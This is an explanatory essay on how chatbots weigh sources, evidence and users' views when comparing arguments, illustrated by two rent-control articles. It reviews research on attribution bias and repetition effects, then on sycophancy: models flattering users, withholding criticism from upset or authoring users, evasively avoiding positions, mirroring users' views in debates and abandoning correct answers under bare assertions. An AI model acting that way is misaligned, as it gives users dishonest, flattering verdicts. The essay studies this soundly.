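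No one can measure the factor this precisely for a real article. Authors also choose which figures to include. If an advocate would have found some favourable figures whether or not the claim was true, the factor is closer to 1 than it appears from those figures.

The case for letting beliefs affect how we assess evidence is stronger, because a surprising result can be a sign of a bad source. For example, the article's figures might be equally likely to come from a sound source, which always reports the truth, or a worthless one, which reports an increase half the time whatever happened. If an increase had a 5% chance beforehand, the sound source would report one 5% of the time and the worthless source 50% of the time. Once the article reports an increase, the chance that its source is sound drops from 50% to 5 / (5 + 50), or about 9%. If an increase had a 50% chance beforehand, the chance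 that the source is sound would stay at 50%.

A chatbot that doubts surprising figures is therefore being sensible, but its doubt doesn't change how strong the report is as evidence. This article would report an increase 75% of the time if one had happened and 25% of the time if one hadn't, so the report should triple anyone's odds that an increase happened, whatever they thought before. The chatbot can tell the user that the figures are surprising and probably unsound without marking the article down a second time for its conclusion.

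A bare assertion still should not get a high score. "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" is true, but anyone can write it, so the sentence has a factor of about 1 and should leave a reader about as confident in the claim as before.

### When each question allows a prior

Sun and colleagues sort tasks by whether a model should rely on the supplied text, its own knowledge, or both. The four questions a user may be asking fall into much the same groups.

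If the user wants to know which article would persuade more readers, the readers' beliefs matter, and the model's own beliefs are useful only as a guess at them. If a chatbot finds article B more convincing because it already accepts B's conclusion, its answer shows only which article persuades the chatbot.

Whether an article is better argued depends on the text, so a judge should set aside any belief about the conclusion. The judge still needs some knowledge of the world to decide whether the premises are acceptable. If article A claimed that rents in a city had fallen to zero, a judge could fairly count that claim against the argument, but not disagreement with A's conclusion.

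Judging which article the evidence supports better requires outside knowledge. A chatbot that knows most studies found a reduction in supply should use that knowledge when it assesses B's claim about supply. It should also say that it is doing so, since a user may only want to know which author documented the case better. The answers to these two questions can differ, as they do for the well-sourced article with the unlikely conclusion.

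This distinction also affects how to read another result from Zahraei and colleagues, who gave seven models an authoritative document that supported a piece of misinformation and counted it as a failure when a model rejected the claim anyway. By their measure, Gemma-2-9b failed 90% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 39% and OLMo-3-7B 19%. Rejecting the claim is a failure if the task is to report what the document supports, but it is the right answer if a user wants to know whether the claim is true. For that user, OLMo-3-7B's low rate is worrying because it means the model seldom rejected the misinformation.

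Finally, a user may ask whose conclusion is right. The model should then use its prior beliefs about the facts, because the answer depends on everything known about the subject and not just on two articles. But whether the city should adopt rent control is partly a question of values, and a model's leaning on values is not evidence. Training can produce such a leaning as easily as it produced an opinion of Dr. Anvik.

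## How it weighs sources and evidence

A user who copies a whole web page into a chatbot usually includes the names of the author and the outlet. The model's training data may include other texts about both, so the names can affect the verdict, as can the model's leanings on the subject. Researchers measure the effect of names by changing only the name attached to a text.

### One statement, ten attributions

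Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements ten times, once with no source and nine times with the statement attributed to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to a language model, or to one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

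When the models weren't told the source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. This is partly because the models were rating text written by similar models.

Agreement fell in all four models when the author was described as "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2% overall and 24.4% on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5% drop was not statistically significant.

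In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement, written by Grok 2, that called for recognizing Taiwan as a sovereign state on grounds of democracy and self-determination. When the stated author was "a person", DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85%. Its explanation discussed the coherence of the argument and added that the statement overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy, under which Taiwan is part of China. When the stated author was "a person from China", the same statement scored 0%, and the explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle.

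A general bias against Chinese authors doesn't explain the whole pattern. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal healthcare by "a person" and 0% to the same statement by "a person from the USA", because it didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese. Germani and Spitale think that the models expect people to share their government's position, and then judge whether a statement fits that position rather than whether it is right. They also suggest that training a model to be politically cautious could have the same effect, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

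### Parties, campaign groups and newspapers

Newer models show a similar effect with political organizations. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) summarizes his own preregistered study, whose plan he published before collecting the data. He used three pairs of opposing short texts, one each on US AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing and Swiss nuclear energy. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and a specialized evaluator called Jev rated the texts under different names, each time in a separate request.

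The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings, from 0 to 1, for the two texts on AI policy. CODEPINK is an anti-war organization, and College Republicans is a student group.

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If GPT-6 Sol simply rated anything from CODEPINK lower, both arguments should have lost about the same amount. If the national-security argument were simply the weaker one, it should have scored low under both names. Loi therefore compares the two gaps:

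(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

A result of zero would mean that the name made the same difference to both arguments. Here the name mattered a lot for one argument and hardly at all for the other, apparently because a national-security argument is unexpected from an anti-war group. Loi found differences larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison for GPT-6 Sol and both Claude models. GPT-4o, the oldest model, stayed below 0.05 on every pair, so newer models are not necessarily steadier. Loi didn't test the texts without a name, so he can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

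The same thing can happen outside politics. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, a 2026 experiment, attributed obscure, profound-sounding statements to a scientist or a spiritual leader. Models treated the spiritual leader as credible when the statements used New Age language and as much less credible when they used the vocabulary of physics. The scientist's credibility changed little.

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), models played invented people and reacted to social media posts by Spanish party leaders. Naming the leader lowered agreement in every combination of topic and leader. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the models were imitating people, and real voters also react to politicians' names.

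An outlet's name can also affect which article a model picks. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and others that are small by late-2026 standards, picked one of three articles about each event. Most of the larger ones favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, the choices shifted with the names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes strengthened the preference.

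Not every label affects a chatbot's ratings. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The models' ratings hardly changed when a label attributed the comment to a human or an AI. The labels had more effect on the study's 505 human participants, who rated fallacious comments about 3.4 when they were attributed to a human, with or without AI assistance, and between 2.4 and 2.6 otherwise.

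The models were probably steady because Nahar and colleagues chose fairly neutral subjects, and "a human" has no expected position on cybersecurity that a comment could contradict. Though steady, the models distinguished less sharply than people did between sound and fallacious comments. Without a label, people rated sound comments roughly 1.4 points above fallacious ones, while the gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and only 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

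Telling a model that it wrote a text has mixed effects on how it judges that text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another author's. But three of the four models Germani and Spitale tested agreed slightly less with statements they were told they had written.

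### Rating whole news outlets

A chatbot's preference for some newspapers would be easier to defend if its ratings of them were accurate. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B with two organizations whose staff rate news outlets, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Developers have since replaced all three models. The procedure was as follows:

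1. The researchers took English-language news sites that NewsGuard had rated, half of them reliable and half unreliable, and kept the 2,302 that were active and had enough text.
2. They saved each site's homepage and removed everything except text such as headlines and descriptions.
3. They asked each model to call the outlet reliable or unreliable, without defining the terms or giving examples.
4. The models also named the outlet's political leaning and listed keywords to explain their rating.

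The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse with reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable. The models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the outlets it rates as high or low in credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the outlets in the middle category unreliable, and Gemini called about half of them unreliable.

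NewsGuard also checks things a homepage may not show, such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes. The models had to rely on what they already associated with the outlet and on how its homepage read. Their keywords for unreliable sites included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and political terms such as "Trump" and "deep state". All three models wrongly rated right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This may be because careful conservative newspapers use some of the same vocabulary as unreliable sites.

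Even an accurate rating describes an outlet's usual standard, not the quality of a particular article. If article A appeared on a site with a poor record and article B in a respected newspaper, that would be a reason to check A's rent figures more carefully, but it wouldn't fill the gap in B's argument.

### When a source is evidence

Whether the name on an article should count depends on what the reader can check. Loi distinguishes testimony, which readers must accept or reject partly on trust, from claims they can verify directly.

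Suppose article A's author writes that ten developers told her they would keep building under the proposed scheme. Readers can't check those conversations, so it matters whether she is a reporter with a record of quoting people accurately or a campaigner for a tenants' union. Her background is evidence, and a chatbot that ignored it would make a worse judgement.

An unexpected source can be especially informative. Suppose a landlords' association had a 30% chance of reporting that rent control had not reduced building if that were true, and a 3% chance if it were false. Its report would multiply the odds of the claim by 30 / 3 = 10. If a tenants' union had a 90% chance of reporting the same thing if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, its report would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Loi adds that the association must really have made the statement, and that making it must have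 involved a sacrifice that gives readers a reason to trust it.

Models don't apply this reasoning consistently. In an earlier, exploratory test by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's borrowing limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the supposed author was Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Its stated reason was that his change of mind made the argument more credible. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 under the name of the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, because the position didn't fit her party. An unexpected position raised one rating and lowered the other, and the model gave no rule for the difference. Loi presented the names one after another within each conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

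If all the steps of an argument are on the page, the author's name isn't evidence of whether the argument is sound. Article B never weighs the loss of supply against the gain to tenants, whether a landlord, a tenant or an economist wrote it. Similarly, it's reasonable to doubt that CODEPINK wrote an argument based on national security, but that doubt doesn't reveal a flaw in the argument.

Kholodilin's count of studies, which a free-market think tank published, is a harder case. Anyone can check that 12 of 16 is a majority and judge what follows from it. But a reader who has only the briefing has to trust that he chose and classified the 16 studies fairly. In such cases, Loi recommends letting the source affect how far we trust the premises but not how we judge the reasoning.

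That doesn't fully solve the problem, because an author can also mislead by leaving out the one study that points the other way, even if every sentence in the article is true and every step valid. The author's interests are still irrelevant if the user asks which article is better argued, but they are a reason to look for missing studies if the user asks which has better support. Once someone has looked, the result should replace the suspicion. If the list of 16 turns out to be complete, we learn very little more from the think tank's name.

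### When two documents conflict

Early research on conflicting documents mostly ignored who wrote them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues examined the relevance and style of the evidence. Other researchers found that models preferred passages that were more relevant to the question and information that appeared more often. Relevance is a sensible first test, but a relevant text can still be wrong.

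Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of the source on 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They wrote pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organizations. The two tables differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version was right. Because everything was invented, no model could fall back on its own beliefs, which can override a document. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and measured the effect of the sources as a difference in probability:

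effect = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)

If a model had a 50% probability of choosing answer A when no sources were given, and a 60% probability when A came from a government agency and B from a social media user, the effect of the sources would be 10 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked highest overall. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When there is no other evidence about someone's nationality, it makes sense to prefer a civil registry to an anonymous account. Popularity is weaker evidence, because a false claim can have a large audience.

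Repetition had a much less defensible effect. When the researchers showed the government's table once and a social media user's table twice, all the models now preferred the user's version. The second copy added no information, but it shifted the probability by about 30 points on average. The shift was about 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but only about 6 points when a single copy carried both users' names, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

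Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preference. Additional training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79% in Gemma 3 4B. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and Schuster and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models.

In the rent-control example, Kholodilin's briefing and his peer-reviewed article report the same review. If article B cited both, the two references would point to the same evidence. Likewise, if a user pastes in B along with a news story that repeats B's figures, the repeated figures add no new evidence.

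### How much a single study should count

Even with reliable sources, a chatbot has to decide how much each result should change its conclusion. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how language models do this with real biological data. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments and, after each one, gave a new probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers then compared these probabilities with the result of the experiment that had tested the hypothesis directly.

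Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. Given one that the experiment supported and one that it didn't, they gave the supported one a higher probability about three times out of four. But by a standard measure of accuracy, their probabilities were no better than always answering 50%.

Both models also overreacted to individual results. The change in a model's odds shows what likelihood ratio it has in effect given to a result. Igoe and colleagues compared these ratios with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and summarized the comparison in a number, β:

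justified ratio = (model's ratio)^β

A β of 1 means the changes are the right size on average. If β is 0.5, a model that multiplies the odds by 4 should have multiplied them by 4^0.5 = 2. Every model had a β below 1, ranging from 0.13 for Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning to 0.89 for a version of Qwen3-30B that the researchers trained for the task. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between. Igoe and colleagues work for Edison Scientific, the company that developed the winning model, but they have released their data and code.

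The models usually revised their judgments in the right direction, but they didn't always give the most relevant evidence the most weight. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too much weight to broad summaries only indirectly connected to the hypothesis. If this carries over to policy, a chatbot might give too much weight to article B's review of about 200 studies, when one good study of a scheme like A's could be more relevant.

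Igoe and colleagues suggest using their method to test how models react to notes on methodology, missing details and conflicts of interest. Sample size would also be useful to test, because it's easy to misread. For a survey result near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people in a random sample. That is about 10 percentage points with 100 tenants and about 1 point with 10,000. But if the survey reached only tenants who still live in controlled homes, it missed everyone who couldn't find one, and a larger sample drawn the same way would miss them too. A chatbot that calls the larger survey better because it is more precise, without considering who was sampled, has overlooked this bias.

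Links made replies on ChangeMyView somewhat more convincing to both people and models, but a link only points readers to a source. A journal's reputation is also indirect evidence. Khan and colleagues replaced the names of journals and conferences with their h5-index, the largest number h such that h of the papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. The models consistently chose higher values. When the names were visible, their choices also depended on the subject. One model chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research and 19% of the time for computer vision. Choosing by journal and subject is sensible when deciding what to read first, but publication in a famous journal doesn't make a weak study sound.

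### Uneven scrutiny

A chatbot can also favour one side without saying anything false. Suppose it compares the two rent-control articles like this:

"Article A relies on a single city, and something other than rent control may explain why rents rose more slowly there. Article B draws on a broad body of research."

Both sentences are accurate, but the first points out a possible flaw in A's evidence, while the second omits that B's evidence may have the same flaw. In some of B's studies, supply may have fallen because of higher interest rates or building costs. Scrutiny is uneven when a judge counts a flaw against only one of two articles that share it.

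The difference is easier to see when the same questions go to both articles:

| Question | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Could something else explain the result? | Yes, the city may have had a weaker economy | Yes, in any study that didn't account for interest rates or building costs |
| Does the evidence match the proposed scheme? | Unclear, because the article doesn't describe the other city's rules | Unclear, because many of the schemes may have been stricter |
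| How large is the effect? | The article reports slower growth but no figure | A count of studies shows only the direction |

Other explanations are still a more serious problem for A, since a local downturn could explain its whole result but could hardly explain the results of most of the studies behind B. A fair reply would mention the problem for both articles and explain why it is more serious for A.

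In an extreme case, when rating the Taiwan statement, DeepSeek Reasoner treated the same flaw as a minor reservation if the statement was attributed to one source and as decisive if it was attributed to another.

A chatbot can also scrutinize two articles unevenly because it reasonably doubts a surprising claim. If it treats B's conclusion as the usual finding, it might examine A more thoroughly, and closer scrutiny usually reveals more flaws whatever the quality of the article. If each question has a 30% chance of exposing a flaw, ten questions about A will expose three on average and two questions about B only 0.6, even if the articles are equally good. The number of flaws is evidence of which article is better only if the chatbot asks the same ten questions about B.

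## How the user's own view changes the verdict

A user who asks a chatbot to compare the two rent-control articles may add "I wrote article A" or "I've always thought that rent control ruins cities". Another user may object only after the chatbot has picked a winner. Either message can change the verdict, even though the articles stay the same.

Sycophancy became widely known as a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after complaints that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

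### Politeness, updating and sycophancy

An answer is sycophantic only if it gives the user's opinion or feelings too much weight, so a kind tone alone doesn't make it sycophantic. If a user who wrote article A asks which article has the better evidence on supply, the chatbot can reply, "Your opening is moving, but B documents its claims better." This reply is polite, but the chatbot would give a stranger the same verdict.

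A change of verdict isn't always sycophantic. If the user wrote article A and replies that most of the studies behind article B examined stricter schemes than hers, the chatbot has a reason to reconsider, but it has almost none if she says only "I still think mine is better".

The user's view has a little bearing on which article makes the better case, because an opinion can be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a rational judge would take a user's opinion into account like any other information. If the articles are about housing, for example, a housing economist's view of them deserves some weight even without reasons, though it is hard to decide how much.

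In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by who turned out to be right. A chatbot that drops a well-founded verdict just because the user disagrees has given the user too much weight, even if the user later proves correct.

### Where it comes from

The usual explanation is preference training: if the raters who compare candidate answers like agreement, the model learns to agree.

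In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. These models first learn to continue ordinary text, then learn to imitate sample answers to requests, and finally learn from preferences. If preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should be low before the preference stage and rise sharply during it.

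Yang and colleagues used three tests. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The second measures how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often, when asked for personal advice, the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions. The table shows averages over the three models.

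| Test | Ordinary text | Sample answers | Preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or spares the user in advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before the preference stage, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest change in the table came from the sample answers, which made the models much more flattering when they gave advice. The sample answers also made the models less sycophantic on the first test, where they became less likely to give up a correct answer.

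The researchers also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with siding with the user, and measured how strongly the training texts produced it. The four collections of text that produced it most strongly all consisted of sample answers, and each model saw between 7 and 43 times as many sample answers as preference examples. The usual explanation still has some support, because within the preference data, the preferred answers showed more of the pattern than the rejected ones in all three models. Preferences do seem to push models towards agreement, but here they added little to the effect of the sample answers.

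The results may not apply to the leading chatbots, which are far larger and whose training data is secret. Also, larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, so a small model could pick up by imitation a habit that the larger model had learned from preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their study makes it unlikely that changing the preference stage alone would remove sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much that stage contributed to an episode like the one with GPT-4o.

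### When the user wrote the text

A chatbot may judge an article more gently when the user says they wrote it. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which now have successors.

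The researchers first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions" in a post, using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. They then sent the same post as if the user had written it, with no further request. GPT-4.1 classified whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly, and its classifications agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample.

In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as someone who had been unpleasant at college. The juror told nobody and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when it evaluated the narrator, but when it replied to the juror directly, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been a good idea.

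When addressing the person concerned, Claude withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts, GPT-5 40.6%, and Llama 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4% or less for all three models.

These figures probably overstate the effect of authorship, because only the first version asked for an evaluation. Some criticism may be missing because nobody requested it, and a reply that evaluates nothing counts as implying no wrongdoing. That alone could make almost all the changes go in one direction. A user who asks which of two articles is better has requested an evaluation, so the chatbot may hold back less, though Li and colleagues' design can't show how much less.

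### When the user is upset

The second half of the same study avoids this problem. Li and colleagues sent the posts again with a note about how the user had been feeling lately. The request was otherwise identical, so the note must account for any consistent difference in the answers.

All seven models withheld more criticism when the user mentioned a feeling. On average, the share of critical verdicts they withheld rose by a further 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. Gemini's share rose by 17 to 25 points, depending on the emotion. Even joy had an effect, so part of the rise may come from mentioning any feeling.

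Most background notes about users' feelings had little effect on Claude, but when users themselves wrote that they were distressed, the share of criticism it withheld rose by 16 points.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 400 posts in which people defend unpopular opinions. A user's negative emotions made most of the models less likely to take any position, and full agreement generally became less common. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of taking no position rose by 63 percentage points on the opinions it had disagreed with, though these made up only about 38 of the 400 posts. Li and colleagues call this avoidance "evasive sycophancy".

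Evasive sycophancy is hard to spot in a comparison of articles because it looks like neutrality. Suppose a user who wrote article A mentions that she has had a terrible month, and the chatbot replies that both articles have their strengths. It may be following its developer's guidance on political topics, it may have rated the articles about equal, or it may be sparing her feelings, and she can't tell which from the reply.

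### When the user takes a side

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, compared two ways of bringing an opinion into a conversation. They tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims about politics, science, philosophy and economics. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported the claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. Each conversation lasted five turns:

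- In the direct version, the user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder each time.
- In the debate version, the user argued about the claim and never asked what the model thought.

Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then classified the final reply. The tested model counted as mirroring the user if it ended up agreeing with the supporter and disagreeing with the opponent.

The median model mirrored the user on 50% of the topics when asked directly and on 78.9% in the debates. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 21% to 87% and GPT-5.4 from 55% to 76%. The median was about 1.6 times higher in the debates, less than the two to three times given in the paper's summary. When asked directly, nearly all the large models stuck to positions such as that the Earth is round and homeopathy doesn't work. In the debates, some of them mirrored the user even on vaccines, climate change and evolution.

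Not every model did this. Claude Opus 4.6 mirrored the user on 37% of the topics in the debates and Kimi K2 on 24%, which was less than when the user asked it directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 8%, but it also took the side opposite the user's, whichever that was, on up to 21% of the topics. This still makes the verdict depend on who is asking, although it isn't sycophancy.

Part of the rise in the debates may come from how Nogueira and colleagues counted, because they told Qwen3.5-397B to look at whether the tested model conceded the user's arguments. A model can concede a good point without accepting the conclusion, as someone might admit that article A's exemption for new homes is sensible and still oppose rent control. The user was also played by a language model, which was more persistent than most people. Nogueira and several of his colleagues work for Maritaca AI, which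 develops two of the tested models, though neither performed especially well.

A user who writes three sentences about why landlords stop building and then asks which article is better has in effect started a debate. Going by these results, that is riskier than asking "I lean towards B; what do you think?", though the study didn't include comparisons of texts.

### What the chatbot has stored about the user

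Even a user who mentions no opinion may have revealed one in earlier conversations, and saved notes or old messages can pass it to the chatbot.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, ending each request with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

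The models gave advice with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile that a language model had written from those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points and come from a statistical model that accounts for differences among students and among conflicts.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a profile |
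|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile's larger effect on the first three models is surprising, because a profile contains less information than the conversations behind it. The reason may be that Jain and colleagues also told the model to personalize its reply when they supplied a profile, which might have made it more agreeable. The experiment can't separate the effect of the profile from that of the instruction. A commercial chatbot with a memory feature may receive similar instructions, in which case the combined effect is what matters to its users.

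Some of the effect did not depend on the user, apparently because a long conversation can make some models more agreeable whatever it is about. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after conversations that a language model had written without any personal details.

The same students also rated short explanations of policies on subjects such as healthcare and taxes. Explanations written using a student's chat history matched the student's politics better only when the model could work out the student's views, and the difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. If two users' earlier messages reveal opposite politics, they could therefore get somewhat different accounts of rent control even if neither has mentioned it before.

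### When the user pushes back

All these influences are present before the chatbot gives its first verdict, but a user can also object afterwards. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether a model treats an argument differently when the user raises it as an objection.

The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently. The first model was right on about half of these. They then showed it the other model's answer in several ways. In one, the first model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. In the others, the opposing answer came as the user's reply. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

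| How GPT-4.1 received the opposing answer | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers with their reasoning, side by side | 13.4% | 39.7% |
| A user's reply with the same reasoning | 23.5% | 49.0% |
| A formal reply with the answer and no reasoning | 10.1% | 21.6% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 10.2% | 33.1% |
| A short objection to one step of the reasoning | 35.2% | 64.0% |
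| "The answer should be C." | 46.6% | 82.1% |

The first two rows contain the same arguments, but GPT-4.1 gave up a correct answer almost twice as often when they came from the user. The largest effect was in the last row, which contains no argument.

Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual, assertive replies can sway models more than detailed reasons. For GPT-4.1, assertiveness seems to have mattered more than casualness. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is as casual as the assertive "The answer should be C", but it made the model give up a correct answer no more often than the formal reply did. The model may also have read "should be" as an instruction. Unlike the formal reply, which asked the model to assess the answer, the assertive one made no request.

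GPT-4.1 didn't give in blindly, since it gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones in every row. Whether an objection makes the final answer better or worse therefore depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If p is the share of disputed questions on which its first answer was correct, the change in accuracy from switching to the user's answer is:

change = (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers given up) − p × (share of correct answers given up)

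In the experiment, where the model was right in half of the disputes, "The answer should be C" raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, compared with 13 for the side-by-side comparison. If the model had been right in 80% of the disputes, the same assertion would have lowered its accuracy by about 21 points, and the side-by-side comparison by only 3. Insisting can help a user who is usually right when disagreeing with a chatbot, but someone less reliable than the chatbot will mostly cause it to abandon correct answers.

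Across all eight models, the side-by-side comparison did best overall, and Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting both answers in a new conversation rather than arguing. Llama 3.3 70B, the most compliant model, gave up 43% of its correct answers in the side-by-side comparison, 80% after a user's reply with reasoning and 97.5% after a bare assertion. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, gave up fewer correct answers when a user's reply contained the same reasoning (26.8%) than in the side-by-side comparison (35.7%), though it gave up 61.2% after a bare assertion.

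Kim and Khashabi found that when the models changed their answers, they bent or abandoned their original reasoning to fit the user's reply and seldom apologized. A chatbot's fluent explanation of why it now prefers article A is therefore weak evidence that it has found a better reason.

Each question in this experiment had one correct answer, which a comparison of two articles often lacks. When two articles make similarly strong cases, a chatbot has weaker grounds for rejecting the user's objection and might give in more easily, but the experiment didn't test this.

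### Giving in or taking new information into account

A model may change its answer after a user states a view because it favors answers the user will like, or because it treats the view as evidence and gives it too much weight. Hiding the user's identity or interests should help in the first case, but in the second, any confident claim in the prompt could change the answer, whoever made it.

To test a model, Atwell and colleagues ask it how likely some outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. They then apply Bayes' rule to its answers to calculate how likely the model should consider X after seeing E.

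Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% chance that rent control would reduce the housing supply in a city. The new evidence is that developers have cancelled several projects since the council announced its plan. The chatbot puts the chance of such cancellations at 60% if supply is going to fall and 30% if it isn't. By these figures, the cancellations should double the odds from 60:40 to 120:40, which is a probability of 75%.

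The researchers then ask for the updated probability in three ways: with no opinion, with an opinion attributed to an unnamed person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the answers are 75%, 78% and 90%, the unnamed person's opinion raised the probability by 3 points, and attributing it to the user raised it by another 12. Atwell and colleagues count those 12 points as sycophancy. The test doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions and other questions people disagree about.

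Atwell and colleagues found clear evidence of this extra shift across three tasks, including moral judgements and predictions of how a conversation would end. It mostly made the answers less consistent with Bayes' rule when a model already reacted too strongly to evidence. When a model reacts too weakly, the shift can make its answers more consistent. If the chatbot had moved only to 65% after the cancellations, a user's opinion might push it to the right number, 75%, but for a bad reason.

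The test's weak point is the assumption that a user knows no more than an unnamed person. Someone asking about rent control in their own city may well know more, so part of the 12 points could be reasonable.

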